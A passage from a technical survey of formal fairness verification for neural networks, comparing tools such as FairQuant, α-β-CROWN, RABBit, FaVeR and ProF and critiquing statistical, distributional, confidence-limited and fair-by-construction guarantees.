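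The contrast between compas-7 and AC5 suggests that the number of attributes matters more than the number of units, but the comparison is not controlled, because the two networks also differ in their data, protected attribute and training. The COMPAS domain also contains only about 624 pairs, so FairQuant can keep dividing it until a region holds a single pair, which leaves little to approximate. FairQuant's stopping rule also inflates the figure for AC5, because a region stays undecided once the tool has found a violating pair in it.

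Other rows of the table suggest that the number of attributes alone doesn't explain the undecided share. BM7 has three more attributes than AC5 and the same number of hidden layers and units, yet its undecided share is a fifth as large. AC1 and AC6 match in both attributes and size, but AC6's undecided share is over four times as large. GC2 has twice as many units as GC1 but a smaller undecided share.

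These networks probably differ in how hard they are to verify because of how much of the domain lies near the decision threshold and how strongly the output depends on the protected attribute there. Neither can be inferred from a network's size. A network of any size is easy to verify if it gives nearly everyone the same label with a wide margin, but even a small network can be hard to verify if its threshold winds through most of the domain.

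Larger networks still take longer to check. On the same attributes, the time rises from a hundredth of a second for compas-1 to 101 seconds for compas-7. Size mainly affects the time needed to check one region, whereas the domain and the position of the threshold determine how many regions need checking. Exact solvers are more sensitive to size, and DeepGemini's queries on COMPAS took over a hundred times as long when the number of hidden units tripled. Separating these effects would require training networks of many sizes on the same data, then verifying each over domains of different widths.

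### General verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Most fairness tools are research prototypes, while general verifiers are tested in a yearly competition and improve quickly. The best ones combine output bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. For an open ReLU with input z, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on its output. DeepPoly sets α to 0 or 1 by a fixed rule, while α-β-CROWN adjusts it for each ReLU to tighten the bound on the network's final output. If that bound is still too loose, α-β-CROWN splits a ReLU into its on and off cases and adds each case's condition to the bound through a second set of adjustable numbers, β. These steps are matrix arithmetic, so a graphics processor can work on many cases at once.

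In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that α-β-CROWN came first, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. α-β-CROWN's developers had added a step that discards parts of a case already proved safe, and say that this more than halved the running time on one kind of control problem. α-β-CROWN won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. A close second was Vibecheck, a new tool that its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

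Two of the 2026 benchmarks resemble fairness queries on tabular data. ACAS Xu contains networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. When researchers first verified properties of these networks, the queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of about two minutes per query. The other benchmark, cersyve, tests whether a safety property holds across a control system's entire range of states, and three tools solved all 12 problems. But its systems have only two to six inputs, whereas Adult has 13 and German Credit has 20. None of the competition's 30 benchmarks is about fairness, so the scores don't show how these tools would perform on AC5.

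The competition's query language was also an obstacle because it could not describe several runs of one network. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, can do this, so a user can now state a fairness query directly instead of first building a merged network. This doesn't make the query easy to solve, and a verifier still has to exploit the fact that the runs are related. PyRAT does this with bounds that record how the inputs and networks relate to each other.

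In *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, Suresh, Banerjee and Singh criticize Khedr and Shoukry's product network because the verifier treats the copies of the network inside it as independent. For example, suppose a network ignores sex and decides by whether income is above $50,000. FairQuant bounds the outputs for women and men separately, so it can't certify incomes around $50,000. A verifier that tracked the difference between the two outputs would find that it is always zero and could certify the whole domain at once.

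RABBit adds branch and bound to this kind of tracking. Splitting the runs jointly lets the bounds use the relation between them, but the cases multiply, so with two runs and a limit of 10,000 cases, each run can be split into only about 100. Each run gets 5,000 if they are split separately, but the later bounds no longer use the relation. RABBit does both and combines the results in a mixed-integer program. Suresh and colleagues designed it mainly for a different problem, in which one small disturbance has to fool the network on several fixed images. A fairness verifier would have to apply the same idea across the whole domain, with no fixed starting point.

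### Images and text

The discussion so far assumes that the protected attribute has its own input, which a verifier can change while holding the others fixed. A photograph has no such input, because a person's apparent sex or race is spread over thousands of pixels and changing any single pixel doesn't alter it. Checking every possible input also stops being meaningful. A black-and-white image of only 28 by 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible versions, and nearly all of them look like noise, so a violation among those would not show how the network treats people.

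One way around this is to put an image generator in front of the classifier. The generator turns a few numbers into a picture, and the verifier searches over those numbers. The 2026 competition includes a benchmark of this type, in which one input sets the distance to a car and four others control the rest of the scene. The two best tools solved 20 of its 21 problems. To check fairness this way, one input would have to change the apparent sex of a face and nothing else. If it also changed the background or the lighting, a violating pair might result from those changes rather than from sex. Even then, a proof would cover only the faces the generator can produce.

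Text raises similar difficulties. Sex can show in a name, a pronoun, a job title or a mention of pregnancy, so replacing one word may leave the sentence inconsistent. For the competition's safeNLP benchmark, the developers write several versions of a sentence, use a language model to turn each into a list of numbers, and find the smallest box that contains all the lists. A verifier then checks that a small classifier gives the same label to every point in the box.

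A fairness check could use versions of a sentence that differ in the sex of the person described. The check would be local to that sentence and would miss any wording outside the box. The box would also contain points that match no sentence, so the verifier could report violations that no text can produce. The proof would cover the classifier, which has 128 hidden units in safeNLP, but not the much larger language model that produces the classifier's inputs.

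Verifying that larger model directly is far harder. The competition has a benchmark of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but its developers had to keep them shallow and narrow, with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Each pixel may change by 1/255 of its range. Language models have billions of parameters, so work on certifying their fairness has turned to statistical guarantees.

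## Weaker guarantees, repair and networks fair by construction

A statistical certificate replaces exhaustive search with random tests. An auditor chooses a distribution of inputs, draws from it, changes the protected attribute in each draw and counts how often the decision changes. If n tests show no violation, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate under that distribution is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 300 tests with no violations, this bound is just under 1%.

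To apply this to a language model, the auditor would draw prompts that mention a person, change the person's sex or race, and judge whether the responses to the two versions differ in a way that shows bias. The auditor needs only the responses, so the method works for a model of any size, even one whose weights are secret. But the certificate no longer covers every input. It allows some violations, holds only for the distribution of prompts the auditor chose, and depends on the auditor judging bias correctly.

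Such a certificate is far weaker than a proof. After 100,000 tests on German Credit that find no violation, the bound would be 0.003%, which still allows violations for up to 13 billion of the 435 trillion possible people.

### Fairness on average, near the data

Wicker, Piratia and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, seek a guarantee that is stronger than testing a sample but weaker than a global proof. They object that a global proof has to cover absurd cases, such as a three-year-old billionaire who applies for a small business loan. Their guarantee covers only populations that resemble the recorded one.

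Let I(x) be the largest difference in score between person x and anyone within distance δ of x. A network has distributional individual fairness if

the average of I(x) is at most ε in every population within distance γ of the data.

The distance between populations is a Wasserstein distance, a family that includes the earthmover distance. The method starts from the people in the dataset and considers every way of shifting their attributes that keeps the average shift within γ. The shift can be spread evenly or concentrated on a few people, and the certificate has to cover the worst case.

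Computing I(x) exactly is hard, so Wicker and colleagues bound it from above. They enclose everyone within δ of x in a box, which gives each attribute its own range, and then pass the box through the network with interval arithmetic. The width of the resulting output range is at least I(x). This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so a lender could do it for each application as it arrives. Solving the mixed-integer program of Benussi and colleagues for the same question can take exponentially many steps.

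The box makes the bound looser. In the earlier example of a learned distance, two people who differ by 4 in one attribute and 3 in the other are at distance 0. Any box around the first person that contains the second also contains a third person, who differs from the first by 4 and −3 and is at distance 4.8. The certificate has to cover the third person too, although that person is not similar to the first under the learned distance.

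The guarantee also covers only an average, not each individual. An average change of 0.02 over 100 applicants can mean that 98 scores stay the same and two change from 0 to 1. And the recorded people are only a sample of the population the network will score.

### Confident decisions only

Another way to weaken the property is to ignore decisions that the network makes with low confidence. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) defines confidence as the highest probability that the network assigns to any class. A network is fair at confidence κ if changing the protected attribute never changes the label of anyone it classifies with confidence above κ. The definition can also allow small differences in other attributes. Under ε-fairness, labels can hardly change anywhere. This definition avoids that problem by letting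 them change where the network's confidence is low.

To check the property, the method runs the solver Marabou on two copies of the network and approximates the probabilities with straight line segments. It was tested on networks with up to 50 neurons.

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Confidence above | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | sex | 0.5 | proved fair | 10 s |
| German Credit | age | 0.5 | proved fair | 11 s |
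| COMPAS | sex | 0.5 | violation | 7 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.5 | violation | 18 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.99 | violation | 26 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.999 | proved fair | 171 min |

With two classes, confidence cannot fall below 0.5, so the German Credit results cover everyone except people for whom the two classes tie exactly. The results are practically full proofs, which Fairify never obtained on its benchmark.

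The COMPAS network has three classes, which makes the approximation of its probabilities much coarser. When Athavale and colleagues ran the network on the violating pair for ethnicity, its true confidence was 0.969. The network is therefore unfair at confidence thresholds below 0.969. It is proven fair above 0.999, but its fairness between those thresholds is unknown. The proof's usefulness depends on how many defendants get a confidence above 0.999, which Athavale and colleagues do not report.

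In the hiring network, the exemption can hide every violation. If a sigmoid turns the output into a probability, no decision in the six violating pairs has a confidence above 0.637. By this definition, the network is therefore fair at confidence 0.64, although one pair in five is a violation. At that threshold the certificate covers 41 of the 60 possible people, and the 19 it leaves out include all 12 people in violating pairs.

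The threshold is also easy to manipulate. Dividing the network's output by ten changes no decision, but its confidence then never reaches 0.57, so the network passes at that threshold without any of its decisions being tested. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that networks with low confidence can pass vacuously, but reply that such networks are undesirable anyway and that making confidence match accuracy is a separate field of research.

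A confidence-limited certificate makes most sense when a person reviews every uncertain case. For that setting, *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) proposes a weaker, symmetric version that counts a pair as a violation only if both decisions are confident. Under it, the hiring network passes at 0.57 even without rescaling.

Their new tool, TwoSafe, computes bounds for both runs of the network together and a bound on the difference between them. When it splits a region, it lets the two parts overlap slightly so that it cannot miss a pair that lies across the cut. TwoSafe handled networks with up to 500 ReLUs, and verification was easier at higher confidence thresholds. On an aircraft network with 300 ReLUs, a proof took 6,742 seconds at confidence 0.7 and 182 seconds at 0.99. However, these tests concern robustness, with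 each input changing by at most 0.1 on a tiny network and 0.01 on the larger ones. A fairness query must let the protected attribute take any of its values, so the two runs start farther apart and the bounds would probably be looser.

### Repair guided by violations

Repair tries to remove the violations that a verifier finds. Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues, in *Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks*, present a tool called FaVeR that alternates between the two tasks:

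1. A solver looks for a violating pair. If none exists, the network is fair and FaVeR stops.
2. FaVeR runs the network on both people and records how much each neuron's value differs between them.
3. It selects the neurons whose difference is at least halfway between the smallest and the largest.
4. Starting from the last layer, it lowers the incoming weights of these neurons, and reverses any change that costs too much accuracy.
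5. It returns to the first step.

In the hiring network, the values for the woman and the man who each have a score of 1 and three years of experience differ by 0.5 at the first hidden unit, 0.7 at the second and 0.6 at the output. The cut-off is 0.6, so FaVeR would adjust the output unit and the second hidden unit, the one that penalizes men.

Fayyazi and colleagues prove that a small enough adjustment narrows the gap between the two people in the current pair. This doesn't make the network fair, because other pairs remain and the procedure can reach its iteration limit before fixing them. The fairness guarantee comes from the solver's final UNSAT result, which covers the whole input domain.

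They tested 26 networks with 10 to 900 neurons and found violations in 23. After repair, the solver found none in any network. Accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points on average and by 2.29 at most, and no network took more than two and a half minutes. The table gives seven examples.

| Network | Before repair | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Similar pairs with different labels, before | After | Time |
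|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM4 | unfair | 89.04% | 86.88% | 15.00% | 0.33% | 50 s |
| GC2 | unfair | 71.33% | 69.33% | 34.00% | 0% | 140 s |
| GC3 | unfair | 71.37% | 69.33% | 51.33% | 0% | 1 s |
| AC2 | unfair | 84.48% | 82.21% | 7.33% | 5.31% | 17 s |
| AC4 | fair | 76.09% | 76.09% | 1.67% | 1.67% | 11 s |
| AC7 | unfair | 81.03% | 78.74% | 6.00% | 0% | 23 s |
| CP4 | unfair | 73.65% | 72.25% | 3.31% | 0% | 2 s |

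Some of these repairs may have worked by making the network give everyone the same label. All five German Credit networks have exactly 69.33% accuracy after repair, and so do the ones that Fayyazi and colleagues repaired with a rival method, REGLO. Networks of different sizes are unlikely to have identical accuracy unless they give the same labels, and labelling every borrower a good risk would be about 70% accurate on this dataset. Four of the five Bank Marketing networks likewise end at 86.88%. The results do not include the share of positive decisions before and after repair, which would show whether the networks give everyone the same label.

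The solver reports that AC2 is fair, yet 5.31% of sampled similar pairs get different labels. The sampling may use a looser definition of similarity than the solver does.

FaVeR's report that AC4 is fair with respect to race also conflicts with earlier results from Fairify and PyCT, which both found violations in a network of that name. The networks may not be identical, since FaVeR's AC7 has an accuracy of 81.03%, while *Correct-By-Construction* gives 84.85% for Fairify's AC7. If the two AC4 networks are the same, FaVeR's proof is wrong. That would also cast doubt on its reported proof that GC5 is fair with respect to sex, which would answer the question that the five earlier searches left open. Another solver should confirm the GC5 result before anyone relies on it.

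### Repair around chosen people

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for a fixed list of people instead of the whole domain. Its tool, ProF, takes 100 records from the training data. For each record, it considers all similar people, meaning those who differ only in the protected attribute or, in a relaxed version, also slightly in another attribute.

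ProF first computes interval bounds on the values that reach the network's last layer for each set. It then adjusts the earlier layers by gradient descent to narrow these bounds, using up to 500 further training records to preserve accuracy. Finally, a mixed-integer program finds the smallest change to the last layer that puts each set's outputs entirely on one side of the threshold. The program uses symbolic bounds because plain intervals would lead to larger changes than necessary.

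Ma and colleagues repaired networks from the Fairify and FairQuant studies for nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. The table compares their average results with those of GRFT, which reduced violations the most of the three rival methods.

| | Before repair | GRFT | ProF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations among the 100 repair records | 9.22% | 2.78% | 0% |
| Violations in the full dataset | 10.56% | 3.02% | 0.43% |
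| Violations among 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 1.31% | 0.33% |
| Loss of accuracy, in percentage points | – | 3.32 | 2.27 |
| Time | – | about 1 s | 18 s |

Only a small part of this result is proved. If sex is the only protected attribute, the guarantee covers 100 pairs, and anyone could confirm it by running the repaired network 200 times. The guarantee means more in the relaxed version, where each set can contain infinitely many people. The large improvement elsewhere was measured, not proved. In five of the nine combinations, the random inputs still included violations, so a verifier that checked the whole domain would correctly call those networks unfair.

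ProF's main practical advantage is that it needs only a few hundred training records, so a company could use it on a network bought from someone else.

Another approach is to add a filter around the network without changing its weights. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Invariants*, train decision trees on fair and unfair pairs to find rules that describe where a network discriminates, such as "aged 20 or under with at most three prior offenses". When a new case matches a rule, the system relabels it or refers it to a person. This removed 40% to 70% of the neural networks' discriminatory decisions, but there is no proof about the rest.

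A filter could come with a proof of fairness if it used the network's output only in regions that a sound verifier had certified. Everyone else would have to be referred. For the Adult network AC5, that could be most applicants, because FairQuant certified 19.12% of the domain.

### Training a network to be fair

Certified training uses the verifier's bounds during training, so that the network learns to be both accurate and easy to certify. Ruoss and colleagues applied this to individual fairness in 2020 with LCIFR. One part of the model learns to give similar people nearly the same internal representation, and certified training then makes the classifier's label stable around each representation. The guarantee is local, so it applies only near particular inputs.

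Training for global guarantees takes much more computation. Wicker and colleagues report that training a network with only 32 hidden units by the method of Benussi and colleagues can take up to 12 hours on a machine with several graphics processors.

In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun try to get a global guarantee without running a verifier during training. They start with a network that is provably fair and update it in a way meant to keep it fair.

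Fairify checks the starting network, which has tiny random weights. Zhang and Sun ran this check for six datasets, using networks with five hidden layers and 124 hidden units, and Fairify proved all six fair in 2 to 38 minutes each. For Adult, it settled 16,000 regions in 38 minutes, while it had spent nearly three hours on 21 regions for the trained network AC7. The untrained networks are easy to verify because they have learned almost nothing; the starting network for COMPAS was 55.6% accurate.

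Training then uses randomized response, a technique from surveys on sensitive topics, in which respondents answer partly at random so that no single answer reveals the truth. Each time the training process uses a record, it keeps the true value of the protected attribute with probability

e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1),

where k is the number of possible values, and otherwise substitutes one of the other values at random. With two values, γ = 1 keeps the true one 73% of the time, and γ = 0 amounts to a coin flip. Zhang and Sun choose γ so that the pulls of the different values on the network's weights cancel on average.

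They compared these networks with ones trained by ordinary training, by LCIFR and by the distributional method of Wicker and colleagues. Each cell below gives the share of test records whose label does not depend on the protected attribute, then the accuracy. The Health dataset contains medical insurance claims.

| Dataset and attribute | Ordinary training | LCIFR | Distributional | Zhang and Sun |
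|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 96.36% / 83.30% | 100% / 83.10% | 99.72% / 83.17% | 100% / 83.23% |
| COMPAS, race | 90.11% / 72.53% | 100% / 66.37% | 100% / 55.37% | 100% / 67.75% |
| Health, sex | 64.10% / 80.70% | 99.10% / 80.90% | 100% / 68.93% | 100% / 80.70% |
| Law students, sex | 25.60% / 84.41% | 51.10% / 84.40% | 90.36% / 83.96% | 100% / 84.40% |

The distributional method's accuracy on COMPAS was no better than the untrained network's, which suggests that it gave nearly everyone the same label. Zhang and Sun's method lost little accuracy except on COMPAS. On Adult, it took 122 seconds to make 100 passes through the training data, 2% longer than ordinary training, while LCIFR took 497 seconds.

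### Whether checking becomes unnecessary

Zhang and Sun conclude that nobody needs to verify a network after training it this way. Their proof does not support such a strong claim, for three reasons.

First, the argument holds only if the starting network's *outputs* are equal for every value of the protected attribute, but Fairify proves only that the *labels* are equal. A network with tiny random weights generally has slightly different outputs for men and women, even if all the outputs fall on the same side of the threshold.

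Second, the proof assumes infinitely small updates. Its linear approximation around the current weights leaves an error at every real step, and 100 passes through the Adult data in batches of 64 records take about 40,000 steps.

Third, an update preserves fairness only in expectation. Suppose a network codes sex as −1 or +1 and multiplies it by a weight that starts at zero. The two values change this weight by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the changes cancel on average if a coin flip decides each person's recorded sex. But the flips in a batch of 64 seldom split evenly, so the first update usually leaves the weight a little above or below zero. The label then depends on sex for anyone close enough to the threshold. Larger batches reduce this drift but don't rule it out.

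The experiments do not fill this gap, because Zhang and Sun checked the trained networks only on test records. A network can show no violations on those records and still have many elsewhere, as the Bank Marketing networks showed. Running FairQuant or Fairify on the trained networks would test the claim directly, but the method is supposed to make that step unnecessary.

A much simpler way to build a fair network is to remove the protected input before training. The resulting network satisfies the basic property exactly. The best network without the protected input is also at least as accurate as any fair network, because every fair network gives the same labels as some network without that input.

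Zhang and Sun do not compare their method with this baseline. The two are very similar in the coin-flip case, because the network receives pure noise in place of sex and can learn nothing from it. Both also leave proxies untouched.

Removing the input is not enough for the stronger properties, which require similar labels or scores for people who also differ in other attributes. Methods that change the training can help with these properties, and LCIFR, the distributional method and Khedr and Shoukry's training all try to achieve them.

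None of these training methods helps an auditor who has to judge a network that someone else has trained. The auditor cannot tell from the finished weights whether the lender used randomized response, or used it correctly. The auditor can easily see whether the lender removed the protected input, but if it is still there, the auditor has to test or verify the network.
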